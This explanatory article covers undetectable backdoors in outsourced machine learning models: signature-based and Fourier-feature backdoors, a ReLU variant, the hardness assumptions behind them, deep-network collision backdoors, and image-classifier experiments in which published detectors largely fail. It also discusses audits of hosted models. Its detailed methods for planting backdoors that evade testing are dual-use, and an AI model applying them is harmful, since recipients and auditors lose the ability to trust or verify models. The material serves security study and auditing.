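# Undetectable backdoors, outsourced training and model audits

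## Who trains the model and who has to trust it

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret, called the backdoor key, change the model's output by altering its input. The alteration is called the trigger. Training takes expensive hardware and scarce skill, so many organisations pay someone else to train their models or use models that someone else has already trained, which exposes them to backdoors. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs that lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images but classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a particular sticker was on it. For some years afterwards, researchers developed subtler backdoors and better tests for them in turn. In 2022, a group of cryptographers proved that in certain settings no efficient test can detect a backdoor.

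*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of a bank that wants a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank hires a company, Snoogle, to train one. It tests the classifier on held-out data, labelled records that were not used in training, and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has kept a backdoor key and starts to sell a "profile-cleaning" service. It tells applicants which few bits of the application to change, perhaps the last digits of the amount, so that someone whom the bank would refuse a loan of $10,000 can apply for $10,003 and get it.

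The bank's test was a sound measure of accuracy, but it draws on ordinary applications, and working triggers are so rare among these that no sample of practical size is likely to contain one. If one ordinary application in a billion carried a trigger, a test on 10,000 applications would have about one chance in 100,000 of including one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of model, searching for small changes that flip a decision or studying the inside of the model would also fail to reveal a backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

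In the loan example, Snoogle is the trainer, the party that runs the training and may be dishonest. The bank is the recipient, which gets the model and relies on it. Often there is also an auditor, a third party that examines the model or its training for the recipient, a regulator or the public. US bank supervisors already expect some such examination. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced earlier guidance, chiefly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and notes that it covers validation of outside vendors' products but is not enforceable. The loan example also raises the question of what a bank could establish about a vendor's model even by validating it as thoroughly as possible.

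### What training does

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A small loan classifier with weights 0.5 and −1 might compute 0.5 × income − 1 × loan, with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and approve the loan if the result is above zero. An applicant who earns $40,000 and asks for $10,000 scores 10 and gets the loan. A neural network chains many such sums together, with a simple non-linear function after each, and may have billions of weights. The layout of the chain (how many layers, how wide, which function) is its architecture.

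Trainers usually find good weights by gradient descent. They start from arbitrary weights, measure the error on examples with known answers, and move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For example, suppose a model with a single weight *w* predicts *w* × *x*, and in the one training example *x* is 2 and the right answer is 6. At *w* = 1 the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so subtracting 0.05 times the slope from *w* raises it to 1.8. The prediction is then 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. After enough repetitions, *w* settles close to 3.

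Trainers also normally start from random weights and feed in the examples in random order. A computer generates the random numbers for this from a seed, a starting value that fixes the whole sequence. For example, anyone who starts Python's standard generator from the seed 42 always gets 0.639 and then 0.025. A trainer who discloses the seed therefore lets others repeat the draws, but this doesn't show that the trainer chose the random numbers honestly. That matters because in one of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only in the random numbers.

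Honestly trained models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. For instance, a classifier may label a photograph of a cat as a dog after someone adds imperceptible noise. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, gives a reason to think such inputs are hard to avoid. Suppose that every input consists of 10,000 independent random bits and that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. By an inequality of Michel Talagrand, about 99% of all inputs then lie within 300 bit flips of an error. The argument depends on the bits being independent, as the notes point out, and the bits of a loan application are not. A backdoor can work on every input and with far fewer flips. Anyone may find a natural adversarial example by chance, but the first backdoored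 input has to come from someone with the key.

### Four arrangements

How much room a dishonest trainer has depends on what the recipient ordered and what comes back.

Renting computation leaves the least to the trainer. The client supplies the data, the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, and the trainer supplies the machines. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) even has the client fix the starting weights. The client gets the trained weights back and can read all of them, which is called white-box access, but it cannot see the training run. The trainer can add as many poisoned examples as it likes or, in the attack that Gu and colleagues allow for, set weights by hand.

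A recipient who has specified the whole training job still does not know exactly what the result should look like. Jia and colleagues point out that honest runs of the same job produce different results because of random variation in the data, the order of the examples, and noise in hardware and compilers. A recipient with the machines to work out the expected weights would also have had little reason to rent any. Still, the trainer either carried out the specified computation or did not. Cryptographic methods for proving that it did apply only when the recipient has specified the whole job, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge.

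Many recipients buy expertise as well as machine time. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) lists lack of skill, along with lack of computing resources, as a reason to outsource training. A recipient without the skill to train a model can describe the task, supply data and set a target accuracy, and it leaves the rest to the trainer. It still gets the weights, but it has no prescribed training procedure to compare the trainer's work against.

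A trainer who designs the architecture can also build a backdoor into it. Gu and colleagues explain that the most obvious backdoor would be a second network beside the first, which detects the trigger and overrides the normal answer. They set this design aside because the user in their scenario specifies the architecture, so the attacker has to hide the same behaviour in the weights. An expert might notice the second network, but a recipient who went to the trainer for expertise may not. Goldwasser and colleagues say that buying expertise is considerably harder to protect than buying computation, and leave the problem to future work.

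A recipient who downloads weights specifies nothing and only chooses among published models. Hugging Face, the main public repository, listed 3,192,960 of them on its *Models* page in October 2026. The recipient has white-box access and whatever documentation the publisher chose to provide, and documentation has become less complete. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the repository's download history in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

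They also describe a growing number of intermediaries who compress, repackage or fine-tune other people's models (fine-tuning is further training on new data). So the name on a download may not be the original trainer's, and a recipient may have to trust several trainers without knowing who they are. The 2020 survey describes how an attacker would exploit this by downloading a popular clean model, implanting a backdoor and putting the result back on the market. The recipient can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network on Swedish street signs, it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

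Finally, a customer can use a model through an API, which passes requests to a model on the provider's machines. The customer names a model, sends a prompt and sees the answer. With this black-box access, the customer cannot even be sure which model replied. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with a provider that secretly routes a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor sends a batch of prompts, scores each reply by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it, and counts the outliers. With 200 requests, the test detected substitution of 10% of requests with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model family, the measured probability was zero, and doubling the number of requests did not help.

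That is a respectable result for an auditor who sees only text. But the auditor needs the advertised model's weights to do the scoring, so the method doesn't work if the developer keeps them secret. Success would also show only that the right model is answering, and that model could still have a backdoor. Outsiders often have less to work with than this auditor did. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), users and outside auditors of commercial services typically work after the fact and can't control the prompts or sampling or see the provider's logs. A dishonest provider hardly needs a backdoor, since it can swap the model between requests. The backdoor matters more when an honest provider serves weights that it got from someone else.

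### Tools from cryptography

The impossibility proofs and most of the proposed remedies use the same few tools, and none of them needs much mathematics to follow.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which for the common function SHA-256 is always 256 bits long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same one. A recipient who downloads 50 gigabytes of weights can hash the file and compare the result with the hash the publisher announced. If they match, the recipient has the publisher's file, but that file may itself contain a backdoor.

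A Merkle tree extends this to collections. Suppose the bank has eight customer records. It hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root. To show that record 3 belongs to the collection, the bank hands over the record and three hashes: those of record 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. Anyone can then recompute the path up to the root. With 1,048,576 records, the bank would need to hand over only twenty hashes along with the record.

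Both are ways of making a commitment, a short value that fixes data or weights so that nobody can swap them later. A trainer who publishes the root for its training data cannot later pass off a different collection as the original. However, a bare hash does not always keep the contents secret. If the hidden value is a loan decision, yes or no, an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, the committer can hash the value together with a long random string and reveal both later. A trainer can also commit to poisoned data, so a commitment does not show that the data is clean.

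A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. If a developer signs its weights, anyone can check that the holder of the signing key approved exactly this file. Without the signing key, it is practically impossible to forge a valid signature on a new file, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. An honest publisher wants signatures that are easy to recognise and hard to forge, and a dishonest trainer wants the same properties in a backdoor trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues build one of their backdoors from digital signatures.

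The final claim is that no efficient algorithm can tell two things apart, a property called computational indistinguishability. For example, Alice tosses a coin in secret. On heads she fills a file with a million truly random bits, and on tails with a million bits from a good generator started from a secret 256-bit seed. Bob gets the file and has to say which kind it is. The two kinds do differ, because with unlimited time Bob could try every seed, check whether any reproduces the file, and almost always be right. But there are about 10<sup>77</sup> seeds, and if the generator is as good as cryptographers think, no feasible method does noticeably better than guessing.

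Stated exactly, let *A* be any algorithm that reads a file and answers 1 or 0, let *R* be a random file and *G* a generated one. The advantage of *A* is

$$\left|\Pr[A(R)=1]-\Pr[A(G)=1]\right|.$$

The two are indistinguishable if, for every efficient *A*, this advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the seed's length. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in that length. Testing cannot establish the claim because it covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. It has to rest on an assumption that some well-studied problem is hard, and cryptographers have not proved any such assumption. In the bank's version of the game, Snoogle takes Alice's place and hands over a model instead of a file, and the bank has to say whether the training was honest.

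## What makes a backdoor undetectable

Defining an undetectable backdoor requires specifying what an honest Snoogle would have delivered instead. Goldwasser and colleagues start from an honest training algorithm, Train, which draws labelled examples from a data source and returns a classifier that answers +1 or −1, for instance approve or refuse. A backdoor consists of two algorithms, called Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor also trains a classifier on the data, but returns a backdoor key along with it. Activate takes an input and the key and returns a new input on which the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer. The new input must lie within a stated distance of the old one, measured by the number of entries that differ or by Euclidean distance.

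The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every source of data, the classifiers from Backdoor and the classifiers from Train are computationally indistinguishable. A backdoored classifier must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one, or an accuracy test would tell them apart. The result matters less if Train itself produces peculiar networks, because a backdoor that is undetectable among those may be detectable among the networks people use.

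Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish several kinds of undetectability by what the tester can see. Black-box undetectability has to hold against every efficient tester who can only query the model, even one who chooses each input based on earlier outputs. White-box undetectability has to hold against testers who have the model's weights. It is the stronger property because these testers can also compute the model's output on any input. Backdoors made by poisoning the training data probably lack this property, since statistical methods have caught many of them. In a much weaker version, the tester learns only averages such as the error rate, which is roughly what a bank learns if it only checks accuracy on held-out data.

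Non-replicability is a separate property, and it matters to Snoogle's business because without it, a customer who has bought ten cleaned loan applications might be able to clean an eleventh without paying. A backdoor is non-replicable if this customer is at most negligibly more likely to find a new adversarial example than someone who has the model but has never seen a triggered input. The ten purchased applications don't count as new. The definition uses this comparison because ordinary models have natural adversarial examples, so it can't require that the customer never finds another small change that flips a decision.

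### Signatures as triggers

Before presenting their black-box backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simpler one that uses a checksum. The trainer divides the entries of the input into *n* groups and picks a secret string of *n* bits. An extra circuit beside the original model checks whether the number of non-negative entries in each group is odd or even. If every group's result matches the corresponding bit of the secret string, the circuit overrides the model and outputs the sign of one particular entry. Otherwise, the output comes from the original model.

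Any given input has a 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup> chance of matching the secret string by accident, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an *n* of about 2,048. To trigger the backdoor, the trainer flips the sign of one entry in each group that doesn't match and sets one designated entry to the answer it wants, which takes at most *n* + 1 changes. Accuracy tests won't detect the backdoor, but anyone who reads the weights can find the string and use it. Enough triggered inputs would also reveal the string.

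Digital signatures solve this problem because checking a signature takes only the public verification key. The backdoored model treats each input as three parts: a message *w*, one bit *y* for the desired answer, and a space σ where a signature could go. If *h* is the original model, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

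Suppose +1 means approval. To get applicant *w* a loan, Snoogle sets *y* to 0, uses its secret signing key to sign *w* and *y* together, and writes the signature into the space. The message doesn't change, so at most *n* + 1 bits change, where *n* is now the length of the signature. This works for any model whose inputs are long enough, and Snoogle doesn't need the training data.

The input must, however, be long enough to hide the signature and the answer bit. Signatures in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, are 512 bits long, and a loan form with five fields hardly has 513 bits that could change unnoticed, so the example of the applicant who asks for $10,003 is a simplification. Images have far more room. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a trainer could use the last binary digit of 513 of them, or about 0.3%, without visibly changing the picture.

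If the signature scheme is secure, the bank cannot efficiently find an input on which the two models differ, because any such input contains a valid signature. Suppose the bank had an efficient method for finding one from the backdoored model's weights. A forger could then build a stranger's verification key into a model in the same way, run the bank's method, and read a valid signature off the result. A secure scheme rules out such forgery, so the method cannot exist. Having the weights doesn't help the bank, because the only key they contain is the verification key, which is safe to publish.

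The backdoor is therefore undetectable with black-box access. A tester who can only submit inputs has a negligible chance of submitting one with a valid signature, so the tester gets the same answers from the backdoored model and the original.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, because each triggered input is a signed message and seeing signed messages doesn't help anyone forge another. The formal proof shows that the customer's ten purchases didn't help them find new adversarial examples. Anyone with the model could replace Snoogle's verification key with their own, sign as many examples as they liked, and use those to look for new adversarial examples. Any they found without forging a signature would be natural adversarial examples, which would also work on Snoogle's model.

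The weakness is that the model contains a checking circuit that honest training would not have put there. As Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out, someone with the weights could inspect the circuit directly. That person still couldn't make a trigger, but would know that the model has a backdoor and which part of the input to overwrite. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the circuit in their general construction. They show that for one signature scheme the whole check fits into four layers of simple threshold and sine units, which might pass for part of a trained network, but they couldn't prove that it would.

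### A backdoor in random weights

A backdoor that survives inspection has to leave every weight looking as honest training would have left it. Goldwasser and colleagues found a suitable place in Random Fourier Features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay that way. Each unit in that layer computes a feature of the input *x*,

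$$\phi(x)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)\bigr),$$

where ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The entries of *g* are independent draws from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *b* is a random number between 0 and 1. The trainer draws many such features and then trains only one weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> for each. The classifier adds up the weighted features and answers with the sign of the total.

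A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list of numbers *s* as the backdoor key, then draws each *g* so that ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. Everything else is honest, including the data and the training of the last layer. To trigger the backdoor, the trainer adds *s* to the input.

Here is what happens to one feature of an input with four entries:

- The key is *s* = (0, 2, 0, 2), and the trainer has drawn *g* = (0.4, 1.1, −0.7, 0.65) and *b* = 0.25. So ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ = 2.2 + 1.3 = 3.5.
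- The original input is *x* = (0.5, 0.2, 1, 0.2). Then ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b* = −0.15 + 0.25 = 0.1, and the feature is cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.809.
- The triggered input is *x* + *s* = (0.5, 2.2, 1, 2.2). The sum goes up by 3.5 to 3.6, and the feature is cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.809.

The cosine repeats after every whole number, so the 3 has no effect, and the remaining half reverses the sign. In general, for any number *t* and any whole number *j*,

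$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(t+j+\tfrac12)\bigr)=-\cos(2\pi t).$$

The shift differs from feature to feature, but it is always close to a half-integer, so all features change sign together. A total of 0.2 becomes about −0.2, and the classification flips. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant in which ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is close to a whole number. The features then stay the same, so two quite different inputs get the same answer.

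Since the shifts are only close to half-integers, an input whose total is almost zero may fail to flip. Goldwasser and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the totals are never too close to zero and making the approximation fine enough. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries and found that some inputs did fail to flip. Their network had 1,200 features, and the key altered 10 of each input's 64 entries. The key flipped 87% of held-out inputs with a coarse approximation and at least 99.8% with a finer one. They compared accuracy in the coarse version, where the backdoored model scored 68.8% and an honest one 68.4%.

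The backdoor leaves a pattern in the weights, but the bank can't feasibly find it without the key. If each *g* is plotted as a point in space, an honest model's points form a round cloud, densest in the middle. The dishonest trainer's points lie on thin parallel sheets perpendicular to the key, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the key can detect the sheets immediately by computing ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ for every feature. In an honest model with a key of realistic length, about 2% of the results would be within 0.01 of a half-integer, and in a finely tuned backdoored model practically all of them would be. Someone without the key must first find the right direction, because from most other directions the sheets look like an ordinary cloud. A tester with unlimited time could try every direction, so the backdoor is only computationally undetectable.

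Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability by showing that any detector of backdoored models could be used to detect pancakes. Suppose a tester could tell backdoored models from honest ones, given all the weights and the training data. Then anyone with a batch of points of unknown origin could use them as the first layer of a network, train the last layer, and give the network to the tester. The result would show whether the points came from a round cloud or from pancakes. So if telling those two sources apart is infeasible, detecting the backdoor is too. The argument holds for any efficient way of training the last layer, including methods meant to produce robust classifiers.

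Collins and colleagues also ran six statistical comparisons of the weights and outputs and found no significant differences, as the theory predicts. But six general-purpose tests are weak evidence about what a specialist could detect, and the theory does not show that a key with ten non-zero entries is safe.

For an input with *D* entries, Goldwasser and colleagues can limit the key to changing *D*<sup>1/*c*</sup> entries for any whole number *c*, with a total length of 2*D*<sup>1/(2*c*)</sup>. If *D* is 10,000 and *c* is 2, the key changes 100 entries and has length 20. The trainer then hides the pancakes in only 100 dimensions and fills in the other 9,900 entries of each *g* with ordinary random numbers. The drawback is that the proof then depends on the difficulty of the 100-dimensional problem.

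### One triggered input gives the key away

Every trigger in the Fourier construction adds the same *s*, so a customer can recover the key by subtracting an original record from its cleaned version. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call this backdoor highly replicable. The customer could start a rival cleaning service, or prove to the bank that the backdoor exists by computing ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ for each feature. Collins and colleagues add that reusing one offset might leave a pattern in stored inputs, even though the model looks clean. The signature backdoor has neither problem, but inspecting the weights reveals it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

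The key to the Fourier backdoor may give its holder no advantage. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that the 2022 paper never analyses whether an outsider could find equally good adversarial examples without the key. They say that for the Fourier construction, an outsider can efficiently find better ones.

The experiment by Collins and colleagues suggests why. When they replaced the real key with a random fake one, it still flipped about 49% of inputs, because a shift of that size scrambles the cosines and makes the answer roughly random. If separate attempts are roughly independent, someone who tried five random shifts and checked the answers would flip more than 95% of inputs. The holder of the real key succeeds on the first attempt, without querying the model. That advantage is useful to a seller of cleaned records,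 but it is much weaker than the exclusive control the signature backdoor gives. Undetectability by itself means only that nobody can tell whether the trainer has a key.

### A variant with ReLU units

Neural networks rarely use cosines. They far more often use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In an appendix, Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a white-box undetectable backdoor for a simple ReLU network. Its first layer is again random, and each feature is the larger of 0 and ⟨*g*, *x*⟩. The network averages the features and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold.

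The dishonest trainer draws each *g* with some extra variance along a secret direction that has few non-zero entries. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input spreads the values ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ more widely. Since the ReLU sets negative values to zero, a wider spread means a higher average, which can push the input over the threshold. The trigger works only one way, so in the loan example it could turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse.

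Suppose the secret direction has 50% extra variance. For an input of length 1, the average is about 0.40. If the trainer adds a vector of length 2 along the secret direction, at right angles to the input, the average rises to about 1.06. Adding a vector of length 2 in some other direction at right angles to the input would raise it to 0.89, because the input is now longer. Most of the increase therefore comes from the added length rather than the secret. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the construction and offer it to show that the approach is general.

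### What the proofs assume

If the hard problem behind one of these proofs turned out to be easy, the backdoor would no longer be guaranteed undetectable, but its key would still work.

The signature backdoor needs the weakest assumption, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes. Cryptographers have shown how to build a secure signature scheme from any one-way function, and that secure signatures cannot exist without one. If there were no one-way functions, anyone with the weights could forge a signature and trigger the backdoor, but most of modern cryptography would be broken too. It is much more likely that a particular scheme will be broken. A large quantum computer would break Ed25519, for example. Trainers could then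 switch to another scheme, but the models they had already delivered would be open to anyone who had the weights and could forge the old signatures.

The Fourier backdoor relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The solver receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a random point from the round cloud and *z* is a number between 0 and 1. Either every *z* is random, or there is a secret direction *u* of length 1 such that

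$$z=\gamma\langle y,u\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where γ is a known scale, *e* is a little random noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The task is to say which of these is the case. Keeping only the points whose *z* is close to one half produces the pancakes, and the backdoor key is γ*u*.

Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. Because the algorithm would work on every lattice, including the hardest, cryptographers are confident that the random version is hard. Collins and colleagues cite a later proof that starts from the older Learning With Errors problem and needs no quantum computer.

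An efficient way to recognise pancakes would expose the Fourier backdoor immediately, because the first layer of the model supplies the points to test. It would also undermine the assumption that the lattice problems behind much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers are hard. If someone solved those problems another way, the proof of undetectability would rest on a false assumption, but the bank would not necessarily have a working detector.

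The ReLU backdoor is undetectable under the assumption that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether a cloud of points has extra variance along some hidden direction with few non-zero entries. Its hardness follows from a conjecture about planted cliques. Among a million people, any two of whom are friends with probability one half, the largest group of mutual friends will have a few dozen members. Someone could plant a larger group by picking several hundred people and making them all friends with each other. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this has happened if the planted group is much smaller than the square root of the population, which is 1,000 here.

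This conjecture is less well supported than the assumptions about lattices. It concerns only random graphs, and no proof links it to the hardest cases of a problem. Less cryptography depends on it, so its failure would do less damage elsewhere. The ReLU backdoor would lose its support, but the other backdoors would not be affected. Researchers continue to build on sparse PCA, however. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way to hide a backdoor in the final layers of an already trained classifier and ties the difficulty of detecting it to the same problem.

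All these assumptions concern what happens as the problems grow, so they imply that detection becomes infeasible for large enough models but don't specify how large. Engineers who deploy lattice-based encryption choose problem sizes by studying the best known attacks. Collins and colleagues did no such study for their backdoor, which they tested on inputs of at most 128 entries, and they warn against inferring any cryptographic strength from those sizes.

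## How far the proofs reach the networks in use

Whether these theorems apply to a recipient depends on the kind of network and how much of it the recipient can see. The signature backdoor threatens customers who can only send queries, with any network, as long as the inputs have room for a signature. But the white-box proofs from 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The image classifiers and language models that people download have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of them.

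Building the Fourier backdoor takes no cryptographic skill, and Collins and colleagues conclude from their small version that anyone competent in scientific computing could do it. They also tried keys that change between 8% and 50% of an input's entries, and found no sign that keys that changed more entries were easier to detect. To check their statistical tests, they compared two honest models and again found no significant difference. This suggests that the tests don't raise false alarms, but it isn't evidence that they would detect a real difference. Collins and colleagues did not reproduce the argument that ties detection to lattice problems or try a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers. They also left open whether the backdoor survives further training or a defence that adds noise to the inputs.

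### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a trainer can hide a backdoor in networks with many layers, provided that the networks meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers from the standard bell curve, and training leaves this matrix alone. It also compresses, turning *n* input numbers into a much smaller number *m*.
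- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. Points that are far apart when they enter these layers stay far apart, and points that are close stay close. The technical term is bi-Lipschitz.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor key is a random list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1. The trainer draws every row of the matrix so that its product with *z* is almost exactly zero. For example, if *z* is (1, −1, −1, 1), the row (0.9, 0.4, −0.3, −0.8) gives 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0. In an honestly trained network with 10,000 inputs, adding *z* to an input typically shifts each first-layer output by about 100. In the backdoored network the shift is practically zero, so the final output hardly changes.

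This backdoor therefore makes distant inputs look alike, whereas the 2022 backdoors make similar inputs look different. Snoogle could not use it to turn a refusal into an approval. It matters more in a system that compares outputs, such as one that checks whether two images match, because the key holder can make the system treat an altered image as almost identical to the original. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such collisions could produce false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems.

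The backdoor is also statistically undetectable, so even unlimited computing time helps a tester little. The largest advantage any test can have equals the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which Bogdanov and colleagues show is at most about √(*m*/*n*), apart from a logarithmic factor.

They also describe a simple test that comes close to this limit. The tester squares every entry of the matrix and adds up the results. With 10,000 inputs and *m* = 100, the total for an honest matrix averages 1,000,000. A backdoored matrix has almost nothing in the direction of the key, so its total averages about 100 less. But chance moves the total by about 1,400 either way, so a tester who relied on this test would guess right only about 51.4% of the time.

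That advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. If a trainer planted separate backdoors in 2,000 such models, their combined total would fall short by about three standard deviations, and an auditor with access to all of them might notice the shortfall.

### How much the key is worth

To measure what a key gives its holder, Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as

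$$\frac{\text{smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest output gap between an input and its triggered version}}.$$

The outsider may pick any two different inputs, while the key has to work on every input. A strength above one means the key holder can do something nobody else can. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that the Fourier backdoor from 2022 has a strength below one by the corresponding measure for inputs that flip a decision.

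The strength of the new backdoor grows exponentially with the compression ratio *n*/*m*. Ignoring constants, it is at least 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup>/√(*nm*), divided by a factor for the later layers. With *n* = 10,000 inputs and *m* = 100, the bound is about 10<sup>27</sup> before dividing by that factor. This part of the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. If they turned out to be easy, outsiders might find equally good collisions, but the backdoor would be no easier to detect.

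The guarantee weakens as networks get deeper. With ordinary ReLU units, different inputs can become identical, which breaks the second constraint. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use "leaky" ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. With the usual shrinking factor of 0.01, each layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100, so fourteen layers would use up the whole 10<sup>27</sup>.

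Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers in its first layer and produces an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the image. They chose embeddings because an ordinary classifier must narrow to ten outputs, one for each type of clothing, and this narrowing also breaks the second constraint. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow a useful network.

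But the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a network of this size. The compression ratio is only about 3, so 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup> is about 8, while √(*nm*) is 448. The guaranteed strength is therefore below one even before the later layers reduce it. The limit on the tester's advantage, √(*m*/*n*), is about 0.57, which gives little assurance to a trainer who wants to stay hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate for particular networks to future work.

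In a separate experiment on single matrices, the key was much stronger than the theorem requires. With 100 inputs and 30 outputs, it brought two outputs within 3.3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of each other, while the best of three search methods got no closer than 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that models with such strong keys are no longer statistically close to honest ones. They think telling the two apart may still be computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

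An honest trainer could use the same key to prove that it trained a model. The trainer reveals *z*, and anyone can check that the model gives nearly the same output for *z* as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else could efficiently find such a pair of inputs. Revealing *z* gives the key away, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that the trainer knows *z* without disclosing it.

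### Image classifiers that someone has already trained

The attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds random noise to some of the weights in a trained image classifier's last few layers, along with a component in a secret sparse direction. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 24 steps out of 255. It creates a signal in the secret direction, and the altered layers carry that signal through to the class the attacker chose.

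The researchers tested the attack on three networks. ConvNet and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and ViT is a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The images came from three datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The figures are averages over ten runs.

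| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Trigger succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
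| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack works best on the Vision Transformers, which lose at most 1.4 points of accuracy. On traffic signs its success rate varies widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. The backdoor also doesn't account for all of the attack's success, since on the ConvNet for house numbers the trigger already worked 28.6% of the time before anyone altered the weights.

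The researchers then ran three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. For each row of the table, they gave each detector ten backdoored models and ten harmless ones. They scored each detector by the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of harmless models it flagged. The average score was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

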